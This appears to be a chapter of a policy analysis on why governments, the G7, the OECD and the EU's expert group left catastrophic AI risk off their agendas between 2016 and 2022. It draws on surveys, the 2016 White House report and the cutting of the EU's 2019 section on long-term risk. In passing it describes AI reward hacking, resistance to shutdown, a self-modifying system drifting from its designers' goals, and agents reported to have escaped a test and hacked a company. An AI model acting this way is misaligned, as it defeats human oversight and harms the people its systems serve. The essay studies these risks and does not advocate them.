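A diplomat who wants to raise a subject needs a proposal, such as a body to set up, a rule to adopt or a report to commission. In 2016, people who took catastrophic AI risk seriously had few such proposals. Good's old idea of a single machine under UN control would have required the major powers to give up machines of their own, and Bostrom had mostly asked for research.

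A stricter rule might have barred anyone from building a superintelligent system without first proving that people could control it, but it would have failed the test of technical feasibility. Bostrom had already said that the obvious solutions fail, so an inspector would not have known what to check. US officials were unlikely to write a standard for systems that nobody had built when they could not yet write one for systems already in use. Schiff quotes the Department of Commerce and its standards institute, which reported in 2019 that people broadly agreed that ethics should shape AI standards but that "it is not clear how that should be done".

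Campaigners against autonomous weapons had an easier task in this respect. They could make the familiar request for a treaty on a class of weapons, and Geneva already had a forum for negotiating such treaties.

The policy stream was empty until late in the period, when Boyd and Wilson (2020) and Guterres (2021) made a few proposals aimed at governments. None of these required anyone to solve the control problem first.

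The lack of proposals explains why there were no treaties or agencies better than it explains why G7 leaders didn't mention the risk. They could have mentioned it without proposing a remedy, much as UNESCO's members accepted a sentence about the long term. Cairney and Jones also cite several studies in which governments adopted vague solutions and may have left the details for later. Kingdon wanted to explain changes in policy, which are much harder to achieve than a change in wording, so something else must have kept the leaders from mentioning the risk.

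### Politics: no public demand

The best evidence on public demand is indirect and comes from the United States. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million public messages about AI posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 from members of Congress. He used statistical models to test whether changes in the public's attention came before changes in Congress's. They did for AI in general and for its economic side, but not for its ethics.

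Members of Congress seemed to respond to the public on only some aspects of AI. The public also wrote far more messages about innovation (about 926,000) than about ethics (about 243,000). Schiff did not count messages about catastrophe separately. He chose the three frames he considered most prominent, and he notes that an "AI safety" frame has become more popular in recent years. This is consistent with the view that few people were demanding action on catastrophic risk before 2020, but doesn't prove it. Twitter users are also not a representative sample of the public, and one group's attention can come before another's without causing it.

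Even strong demand might not have reached the officials who wrote US policy. Schiff found that only 13 of the 63 federal documents he studied treated public opinion as something to consider, and few gave any figures for it.

Interest groups did not help either. The companies, trade unions and civil society groups that took part in the OECD's work each had their own interests to protect, such as sales, jobs or civil liberties. Human extinction would hurt all of them about equally, so arguably none had a particular reason to take it up. Changes of government also failed to open a policy window. The US presidency changed hands in 2017 and 2021, but neither incoming president had campaigned on catastrophic AI risk.

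A skilled policy entrepreneur might still have made some progress. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022), a dissertation on US AI policy, reports a field experiment in which persuasive stories about AI engaged state legislators as effectively as technical information did. If diplomats respond similarly, the shortage of data on catastrophic AI risk was less of a handicap than it appears. The comparison is limited, however, because state legislators do not need the agreement of 192 other governments.

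### How much the model explains

The three streams are suspiciously easy to fill in for AI. The model would have seemed to fit just as well if states had debated human extinction from AI in 2018. An analyst could then have called AlphaGo's 2016 victory over a champion Go player the focusing event and Bostrom's book the ready-made idea.

Critics have complained for years about how researchers apply the multiple streams model. Cairney and Jones argue that it has a low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study. They cite a review of 311 applications in which only 39 had clearly stated hypotheses. In their own sample of 41 applications, three tested any hypotheses. Cairney and Zahariadis, who are more sympathetic, also ask whether researchers can turn a flexible metaphor into something they can measure.

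DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis (2024) accept much of this in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a guide to using the model properly. They reply that an international network of researchers has since agreed on shared hypotheses and begun to test them, and they set out best practices for defining and measuring each part of the model. They also counted 334 articles that applied the model between 2014 and 2022, so interest in it has not faded. Their reply is a good one for future research, but it helps less with AI before 2023, because anyone choosing what counts as a focusing event already knows the outcome.

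In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) find a different weakness in Kingdon's model. Kingdon assumed that officials have too much information and too many possible solutions, but when a problem is new, they may have almost none of either. Hemesath and Wenzelburger imagine a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows whether the change is permanent or even what to measure. People can argue over whether to build sea walls or restrict housing only once they have data, and Kingdon's model was designed for that later stage.

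Catastrophic AI risk was still at the earlier stage. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect that, without a focusing event, such a problem will usually stay among experts, few worked-out proposals will exist, and politicians will hold back for fear of failure or a backlash. This is a fair description of 2016 to 2022.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger also point out that governments sometimes act on very little evidence. The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops for a time, and some governments took a precautionary approach to nanotechnology. According to Hemesath and Wenzelburger, this can happen when a trusted figure persuades the public that the uncertainty is itself dangerous. Politicians then adopt a general precaution that has worked elsewhere. Hawking was a highly trusted scientist and made that kind of argument about AI in 2014, yet governments did not respond. Perhaps he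 persuaded too few people, or perhaps a machine that may exist in 2050 frightens people less than the food they eat now. Hemesath and Wenzelburger say that their ideas still need testing. They published them well after 2023, so although the ideas fit the AI case well, they were again applied in hindsight.

Kingdon's model explains why a well-publicised warning can achieve nothing if no proposal comes with it. It also explains why official attention can stay near zero for years and then jump, so the jump in 2023 does not prove that officials had been hiding their concern.

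Kingdon's model is much weaker at explaining why the streams were so empty. The lack of public demand, for example, itself needs explaining. The six competing explanations can be read as attempts to account for these gaps. Capability surprise would explain the late focusing event, and the small size of the risk community would explain the shortage of entrepreneurs and proposals. If ethics specialists controlled the drafting, they would have read accidents as evidence of unfairness. Fear of ridicule and rivalry between states would both have discouraged politicians from sponsoring the subject. The claim that the risk was too speculative could explain the most: why there was nothing to measure and why nobody could write a rule that an inspector could enforce.

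## The view that the risk was too speculative for policy

Officials may have heard the warnings and found too little evidence for them. This position was easy to defend in 2016. No AI system then in use could have escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. AlphaGo could beat a champion at Go but could do nothing else. Nobody had seen a machine gather power or resist shutdown in the way Bostrom described, so his case rested on reasoning about systems that nobody knew how to build. AI developers disagreed about whether that reasoning was sound.

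AI experts had also been wrong before, usually by expecting too much. AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. Researchers who reviewed 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put human-level AI within 20 years. Both examples come from footnotes in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which is the clearest official statement of the view that the risk was too speculative.

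### What US officials concluded in 2016

The council coordinates science policy across US federal agencies. It published its report in October 2016, after five public workshops and 161 written submissions. Its officials wrote that if superintelligent machines came to control many critical systems, people could end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

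*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report, argued that general AI was at least decades away and that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. In either case, governments should work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on longer-term ones. If that is right, the White House could set these policies without deciding whether Bostrom was correct.

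This response did not dismiss the risk. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to control superintelligent AI, called the outcome "very promising". In an interview that MIRI quoted, President Barack Obama similarly thought general AI was a long way off, but saw "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks that would show it was coming, so that a later generation could "figure it out".

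A panel of seventeen experts convened by a Stanford University project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, was more dismissive. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), came out a month before the White House report and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. But its task was to describe life in a typical North American city up to 2030, leaving out military uses. Bostrom was mostly worried about later decades, so the panel's finding hardly bears on his argument.

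The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, was sceptical too. It told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom had presented it. In the same submission, which MIRI excerpted, it still called safety research "urgently needed" and asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

The White House argument had problems that officials could have noticed at the time. It claimed that the same policies would do whether or not fears about general AI were justified, but that is true only if there will be plenty of time to change course later, which was the point in dispute. The administration wanted AI to advance faster, and the National Science and Technology Council quoted Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, as saying his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it. Faster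 progress makes sense if general AI is harmless or very remote. If developers are on course to build something they can't control, faster progress leaves them less time to learn how to control it, and a government would want to spend far more on control and perhaps less on everything else.

Officials were also surer about dates than their evidence allowed. In a covering letter, Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence across the board within 20 years (by 2036). Yet the council cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and reported that half the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. There were reasons to discount the survey, which used a fairly loose definition of human-level AI and had Bostrom as an author, but even odds by 2040 still fit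 badly with "very unlikely" by 2036.

Within weeks, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained about the report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). Officials had noted that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did not want to alarm the public. He had no evidence for this, but if he was right, officials had reasons they did not state.

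### Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend in 2016. It can repair dangerous roads, which will save 10,000 lives, or pay for research that will cut the chance of human extinction from AI by a tenth. About 7.5 billion people were alive that year. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 7.5 million lives, and cutting it by a tenth saves 750,000, or 75 times as many as the road repairs. If the chance is one in a million, the research saves only 750 expected lives, far fewer than the road repairs. The two options save the same number of expected lives if the chance is about 1 in 75,000.

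Some officials will refuse to estimate the probability at all. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House that without "any quantifiable risk" officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms. His objection has merit because analysts work out the chance of a car crash by counting crashes, but there are no AI takeovers to count, so any figure is a matter of opinion. Those opinions also vary greatly with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which college graduates put the existential risk from AI nearly a million times higher under one wording than under another. Estimates that far apart could easily fall on either side of the 1 in 75,000 threshold, in which case the wording of the question would decide the policy.

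The usual reply is that a government still makes a choice when it declines to estimate the probability. If it spends the whole billion on roads, it has acted as if the chance were below 1 in 75,000, even if nobody in it considered that figure. This is correct, but the assumption that research would remove a tenth of the risk is also a guess, and in 2016 it was arguably the less well supported of the two.

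Other officials accept an estimate of the probability but don't think it should decide policy on its own. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, research that cuts it by a tenth has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction. A government that funded this research instead of road safety measures that would have saved 10,000 lives would almost certainly have let those people die for no benefit. If governments always chose the option that saved the most expected lives, they would end up funding whoever described the biggest disaster, because a large enough loss outweighs any probability, however small.

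That is a good reason to distrust the rule when the probability is one in a billion and comes from a single advocate. It is a much weaker reason at 1 in 1,000, since governments already pay astronomers to look for asteroids that are far less likely than that to strike this century. It is almost no reason at 5%, which is roughly the probability AI researchers gave when surveyed.

### What AI researchers thought

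In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The team published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), too late for the White House report. Grace and others ran very similar surveys in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | Year with even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
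|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

The 5% is conditional on such machines existing at some point, so the overall chance is somewhat lower. Estimates also varied widely. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while nearly half put it at 10% or more.

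Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. To limit this bias, the surveyors left the subject out of their 2016 invitation. They also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in background. Bostrom's institute helped to fund that survey, which a sceptical official might have held against it. Two members of Grace's team joined other researchers for a survey in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports an almost identical date from that survey, 2060. The median answer to a similar question about extremely bad outcomes was 2%, which is less than half of Grace's figure but still about 1,500 times the break-even point in the roads example.

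The exact numbers are not very reliable. In 2022 the surveyors asked one group for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The surveys do show that a typical researcher who answered did not regard the danger as negligible.

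Grace's team also asked researchers about Stuart Russell's warning that a very capable machine will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2016, 70% said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought that working on it was less valuable at the time than other problems in AI. The White House had reached much the same position, that the problem was real but should be dealt with later. On this evidence, officials were agreeing with the field rather than ignoring it.

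If weak evidence kept the risk off the agenda, attention should have grown as the evidence did. The survey evidence for this is mixed. From 2016 to 2022 the median risk estimate stayed at 5% and the expected date moved by one year, so officials who followed these figures had little reason to reconsider. But the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 69%, and the share who put Russell's problem in the top two of five categories of importance rose from 39% to 58%. Governments did not react, although they had only a few months between the 2022 results and the release of ChatGPT.

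In the autumn of 2023, experts expected the technology 13 years earlier than they had before, but their median estimate of the risk once it arrived had not changed. Grace and colleagues published these results after the Bletchley summit, so governments can't have been responding to the survey, though they may have been responding to the same advances.

### Whether anyone went looking for evidence

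Hagemann wanted officials to avoid alarming language unless a risk could be quantified. Calling a risk speculative can be a fair description of the evidence, but he came close to using it as a reason not to collect any. Quantifying the risk required research, and companies tend to underinvest in research with no early payoff.

Some of that research was already possible in 2016, when Bostrom's institute sent the White House four topics it called "shovel ready". One was how to build a learning system that has no incentive to resist human interruption. Another was how to stop a system from finding destructive shortcuts to its goal, such as causing problems to collect a reward for solving them. Computer scientists could study both in simple software without waiting for superintelligence.

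White House officials called the longer-term risks "speculative", as European experts later did in a draft of their ethics guidelines, but still recommended in writing that a federal subcommittee monitor AI and report regularly to senior officials on milestones. They also wanted to track progress abroad and have companies say when a milestone was near. They foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive.

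Researchers at the workshops had suggested milestones to watch for. One was a system that could learn to translate English into Spanish and then use what it had learned to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Another was a single method that could do work previously requiring several. Language models have since reached the first and arguably the second.

There seems to have been little follow-up, since Schiff rarely found AGI mentioned in US strategy documents up to 2020. Intergovernmental bodies had nothing to follow up, because the G7, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO did not ask anyone, in the texts they adopted, to watch for general AI or study the danger from it.

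### The sceptics' case now

Scepticism about extinction risk continued after 2023, and some of it has become more rigorous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal, but argues that this doesn't mean the system will pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

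People who believe in the risk usually reply that designers may give a machine the wrong goals by accident. There are real cases, such as an AI agent that was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that these cases involve very simple systems with crudely specified goals, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for the right moral reasons.

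Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in 2021. They proved, roughly, that under most ways of assigning value to outcomes, a machine does better by keeping its options open, which includes not being switched off. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about which goals a machine will end up with by counting possible goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but a well-raised person who helps her does so because of their upbringing, not just by luck. He thinks training could shape a machine's values in a similar way. He concludes that governments' current level of concern needs a much stronger argument than it has.

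This is a serious objection to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. It does less to show that catastrophe is unlikely, because the conclusion of an incomplete argument may still be true, and the roads example suggests that even a modest probability matters a great deal. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a model can give a good answer about ethics and still behave badly during a task, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they broke out of a test and hacked another company. The objection also does not apply to people who use AI to make a pathogen, since they can do so even if the AI has no harmful goals of its own.

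Expert doubt is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Some of them may be sceptical of arguments they haven't encountered, though some worried experts may also be unfamiliar with those arguments.

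The claim in the 2016 case that has held up worst is that powerful AI was very far off. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but it took three. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859. Independent mathematicians confirmed the 17-million-line proof with several proof-checking programs.

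Thorstad's question of whether capable AI would seek power remains open, since a machine that is good at mathematics need not do so. But it is no longer safe to assume that AI will remain too weak for the answer to matter. Officials in 2016 had learned from Simon's chess prediction to expect AI to take longer than forecast, and it has since progressed faster than forecast.

Given what was known at the time, the White House was right not to write rules for superintelligence, because there was no dangerous system to regulate and most researchers said the problem could wait. It was overconfident in its forecast for the next 20 years and in its view that policy depended little on that forecast, but its advice to monitor AI and fund research was sound. The intergovernmental bodies are harder to defend because they recommended neither.

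The White House report also shows that officials could consider the risk speculative and still discuss it. Within a page, they wrote plainly about human extinction and judged it remote. The G7 leaders could easily have done the same at Charlevoix two years later, so doubts about the evidence do not fully explain why they didn't mention the risk.

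## How long-term risk was cut from the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines

The European Union's ethics guidelines for AI are better evidence than the texts the G7 and G20 adopted, which don't show whether anyone ever proposed a passage on catastrophic AI risk. An expert group published a draft of the EU guidelines in December 2018 with a section on long-term risk, then cut most of that section before presenting the final version in April 2019. One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained about the result in the press almost immediately.

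No government negotiated the guidelines, so they are direct evidence of how experts treated long-term risk, but only indirect evidence of how diplomats did. Still, governments relied on expert groups like this one for their first drafts. The OECD's experts were developing its AI principles during the same months.

### The group and its task

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and asked it for a set of ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. The Commission wanted more investment in AI, preparation for its social and economic effects, and an ethical and legal framework. This task allowed the experts to consider catastrophic risk but did not require it.

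The group had 52 members: 23 from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta added the trade associations to the companies and got 26, half the group. They counted only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the group was too dominated by industry and had no academic expert on data protection.

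The risk community was represented in the group. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, was one of the 52 members, and Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin advised the group. Metzinger, who teaches at the University of Mainz, was a member for the European University Association, which represents some 800 universities. He did not represent the risk community, but he became the most visible defender of the section on long-term risk.

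### The section in the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 18 December 2018. Its first chapter ended with five "critical concerns". Four were about identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring of citizens by public authorities, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, was headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

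The experts said they had not agreed on how serious any of the five concerns was. They singled out section 5.5 as "highly controversial" and asked the public for its views.

The experts began the section by conceding that all existing AI was limited to particular domains and needed trained people to specify its targets. They called long-term concerns "by their very nature speculative" and wrote that such scenarios might be very unlikely, though the harm could in some cases be very high. They gave three examples: AI with conscious experience, AI that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. They said all three still seemed to belong to the very distant future.

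In footnote 20, the experts explained the danger of something like Good's intelligence explosion. They warned that an AGI that designs its own successors might lose alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing guaranteed that its goals would survive the process. For example, a medical system built to keep patients alive might design a successor that aims for a high recorded survival rate, and the next version might learn to raise that rate by turning away the sickest patients. Bostrom had worried more about a machine that keeps a badly chosen goal than about one that loses a well-chosen goal, which is the danger footnote 20 describes.

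The other two examples had less to do with catastrophe. The experts feared that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers or need rights, and that machines with their own moral judgement would make it harder to hold people responsible. Putting all three examples in one section probably made the section harder to defend, because a member who took loss of control seriously but thought conscious machines were fanciful would have had to argue for both.

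The experts asked for very little, and nothing that would have forced a company to withdraw a product. They wanted people to keep the long-term concerns in mind and to spend resources on reducing the uncertainty about them, much as the White House had recommended in 2016. In the footnote, they added that research on self-improving AGI should meet safety conditions. Although the draft never mentions extinction, it still clearly mentions catastrophic AI risk by the standard of the Bletchley Declaration, because it describes how people might lose control of an AI system.

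### The consultation

The public could comment until 1 February 2019, and the group received more than 500 responses. It also met representatives of the member states before revising the text, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). National officials therefore had a chance to discuss a passage on self-improving AGI months before ministers adopted the OECD principles.

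The European Humanist Federation's *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* called for more attention to risk but did not discuss AGI. Under the heading "Long term risks", the federation wrote that it was "highly alarming" that the experts could not agree on such basic threats, and it suspected that money was behind the disagreement. But the threats it then discussed were mostly current ones, such as Google software that had labelled a photo of a young Black couple "gorilla", a delivery service that left out poor neighbourhoods, and insurers whose interests might influence medical advice. The federation would have had little reason to object if the AGI passage were removed.

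Other respondents thought the draft was already too gloomy. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) warned that a negative tone might put European students off careers in AI, and said the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". The risk community also took part. CSER's *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019) offered suggestions on matters such as cybersecurity and openness. These few responses, out of more than 500, do not show what most respondents wanted.

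### The two versions compared

The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The experts had cut most of the section on long-term risks, leaving a short paragraph under the same heading. Klöver and Fanta wrote, inaccurately, that the section had "disappeared completely" apart from a hint in a footnote.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | First chapter, on the ethical purpose of AI | Among examples near the end, after the three main chapters |
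| Standing of the concerns | "by their very nature speculative" | People can hypothesise about them |
| Probability and harm | Probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | Potentially high impact, uncertain development |
| Examples | Conscious AI, moral agents and self-improving AGI, all in the main text | A longer list, including superintelligence, in a footnote that adds that many people find these unrealistic |
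| How things might go wrong | Three explanatory footnotes, including the one on lost alignment | No explanation |
| What to do | Keep the concerns in mind and invest in reducing the uncertainty | Keep them in mind and assess them regularly |

The most important cut was the explanation of how a self-improving system might come to act against its designers' wishes. Someone who read only the final text would learn that some people worried about superintelligence and many others did not, but would have no way to judge who was right.

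Not every change weakened the section. The experts dropped the word "speculative" and asked for regular assessment, which is arguably a firmer request than the draft's, although they did not say who should do the assessing. Even after the cuts, the guidelines named AGI and superintelligence, which brought them closer to a clear mention of catastrophic risk than anything the G7, the OECD or the G20 adopted.

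Few officials are likely to have noticed that long-term risk had been cut. The European Commission's web page on the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), summarises seven requirements for AI systems. The closest any of them comes to the long term is a statement that AI should benefit future generations, followed by a call for it to be sustainable and environmentally friendly.

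### Who wanted the section out

Klöver and Fanta report that two members of the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely and known from science fiction, but he thought the group should not ignore them. Other members thought this went too far.

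The experts recorded the dispute in the draft, so there is no doubt that it happened, but who threatened what is much less certain. Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members of the group, but they do not say who told them about the threats, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. They were also wrong about how much of the section had been cut, and their quotation from the surviving footnote does not match the official wording, perhaps because it was translated into German and back.

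If Dignum and Floridi's threats were real, their motive matters, because each possible motive fits a different explanation of why the subject stayed off official agendas. They may have thought the scenarios were impossible, or too remote for guidelines aimed at companies already using AI. They may also have worried that a passage on conscious machines would discredit the rest of the document. Klöver and Fanta do not say which of these motives, if any, applied. They mention that Floridi had recently been due to advise Google on its ethics board, but give no evidence that this affected his view.

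The group's procedure would have favoured anyone who wanted the section removed. The group hoped to reach consensus in principle on the first two chapters, including this section, at a meeting on 14 February, and had to deliver the whole text in March. Cutting a disputed passage is much faster than rewriting it until everyone accepts it. Losing two prominent members over a page about the distant future would also have embarrassed a group whose purpose was to show that Europe took ethics seriously.

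Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, reported that he and Metzinger worked on some text for the guidelines late in the process, but that it was not included in the final version. He did not say what the text was about.

### The separate dispute over red lines

Metzinger also lost a separate argument over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

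Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group's many industry representatives pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Metzinger objected that some things, especially fundamental rights, should not be negotiable.

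The December draft already put all four uses on that list under the milder heading of "critical concerns", so the red lines had been softened before the public saw anything. The experts cut the long-term section only after that draft came out.

Companies also had a clearer motive to oppose red lines than to oppose the long-term section, which banned nothing that anyone was selling. A firm that sells facial recognition loses business if Europe bans it. Metzinger himself thought industry had one good argument, that strict standards would drive research to countries with lower ones. Some companies may still have been glad that the long-term section was cut, since talk of uncontrollable machines is bad publicity, but the reported threats came from two academics.

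Metzinger's public criticism made the disputes harder to tell apart. In an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they "ignore long-term risks". He also accused industry of "ethics washing", or holding ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation. Two years later, in *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German higher education magazine Forschung & Lehre, he said that it was mainly business representatives who had stifled more serious ethical proposals. But he did not mention AGI. His examples were the professorships in AI ethics he had wanted at every European university and the treatment of autonomous weapons in the EU's draft law on AI.

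Metzinger criticized the guidelines but still thought they were the best in the world on the subject. Because he largely supported them, he is a more credible critic than someone who had opposed them from the start. But he lost both arguments, and the other side might describe them quite differently.

### Which explanations the case supports

The case lends some support to the view that officials and experts found the risk too speculative. The experts used that word in the draft, and their final footnote noted that many people thought the scenarios unrealistic. But low probability alone is a weak reason to cut the section, because the draft had already conceded that the probability was low and asked mainly for research. The experts already had a compromise much like the White House's and chose to weaken it.

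The evidence for the framing explanation is mixed. If the reports are right, specialists in ethics led the opposition, as that explanation predicts. Palladino, in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, found that the group formed a community of experts strongly committed to fundamental rights, and he thought the Commission's call had probably attracted such people. Someone who joins a group to protect privacy and equality may well regard self-improving AGI as a distraction. However, the ethical framing did not keep long-term risk out of the draft. The section's main defender, Metzinger, was also a philosopher, and he found it natural to treat the suffering of conscious machines and the loss of human control as ethical questions.

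The marginality explanation fits this case worst, at least in its simple form, which holds that official texts left out the risk because nobody was there to raise it. Tallinn was a member, CSER's researchers gave advice, and somebody got a clear warning into a published draft. One or two sympathetic members out of 52 may still have been too few. Klöver and Fanta do not mention Tallinn, so he may also have said little about this section or had other priorities. But in a group that works by consensus, numbers matter less than what each side is prepared to do, because the group will remove a passage if two members would leave over it and nobody would leave over its removal.

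## The ethics and fairness framing of AI policy

Members of the European Union's expert group argued over long-term risk before cutting most of the material on it from their guidelines. Many other people who drafted AI principles probably never had that argument. Once officials treat AI as a question of ethics and fairness, they can leave out catastrophic risk without anyone proposing, opposing or noticing the omission.

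### How a frame leaves a subject out

Suppose a minister asks an official in 2019 to write national principles for AI within three months. Newspapers have reported on court software that misjudged Black defendants and on a firm that used voters' data without their consent, so the official lists bias, privacy and unexplained decisions as the problems. She consults people who understand these problems, such as data protection lawyers and computer scientists who measure bias. They recommend what they know how to do: audits, impact assessments and a right of appeal. To save time, she takes her headings from the OECD. None of the people she consults has a reason to bring up loss of control, though none is hostile to work on it. The next official may copy her headings.

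*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found that when guideline drafters told developers to avoid harm, they mostly meant discrimination, breaches of privacy or bodily injury.

Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark studied seven public statements on AI ethics, according to EngageMedia's *A critical view of AI ethics*. They found a shared assumption that ethical design is a job for experts, such as AI companies, leading academics and lawyers, and that other concerned people are merely stakeholders. If so, the people who choose the experts also decide much of what AI ethics covers.

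Hagendorff (2020) reviewed 22 major guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and observed that they focused on problems with available remedies. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80% of them, and engineers have technical fixes for these problems or could develop them. Several technology companies already offered tools for reducing bias in a model, but nobody could offer one for controlling a superintelligent system.

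The clearest example of this copying is the G20, whose ministers adopted the OECD's principles within three weeks. Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the EU expert group, describes another case in *Artificial intelligence by any other name* (2022). Governments widely adopted the group's phrase "trustworthy AI", which it had defined as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, with seven detailed requirements. Stix worried that they would reuse the phrase without the requirements. If governments could drop the requirements, they were unlikely to keep a footnote on superintelligence.

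Drafters also worked in a hurry and at about the same time. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 guidelines and policy documents, 129 of which came out between 2017 and 2019.

### What the surveys of guidelines measured

Four surveys have examined these documents, but none quite measures how often drafters left out catastrophic risk.

Jobin and her colleagues found 84 documents by April 2019 by searching Google, lists of guidelines and the references in documents they had already found. They tagged the relevant passages and sorted them into eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. None of the eleven is about extinction, loss of control or the long term. A passage on any of these would probably have gone under "non-maleficence", the duty to avoid harm, which also covered safety,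 security and precaution and appeared in 60 documents. The totals therefore don't show that one of the 84 documents, the 2016 White House report, openly discussed human extinction.

Hagendorff made the strongest claim in an early version of his paper (2019), where he wrote that none of the guidelines covered existential threats or a hostile AGI and called this the most striking omission. In the published version, he still noted that the guidelines do not discuss AGI, but he now thought there was good reason to leave it out because the technology was "purely speculative".

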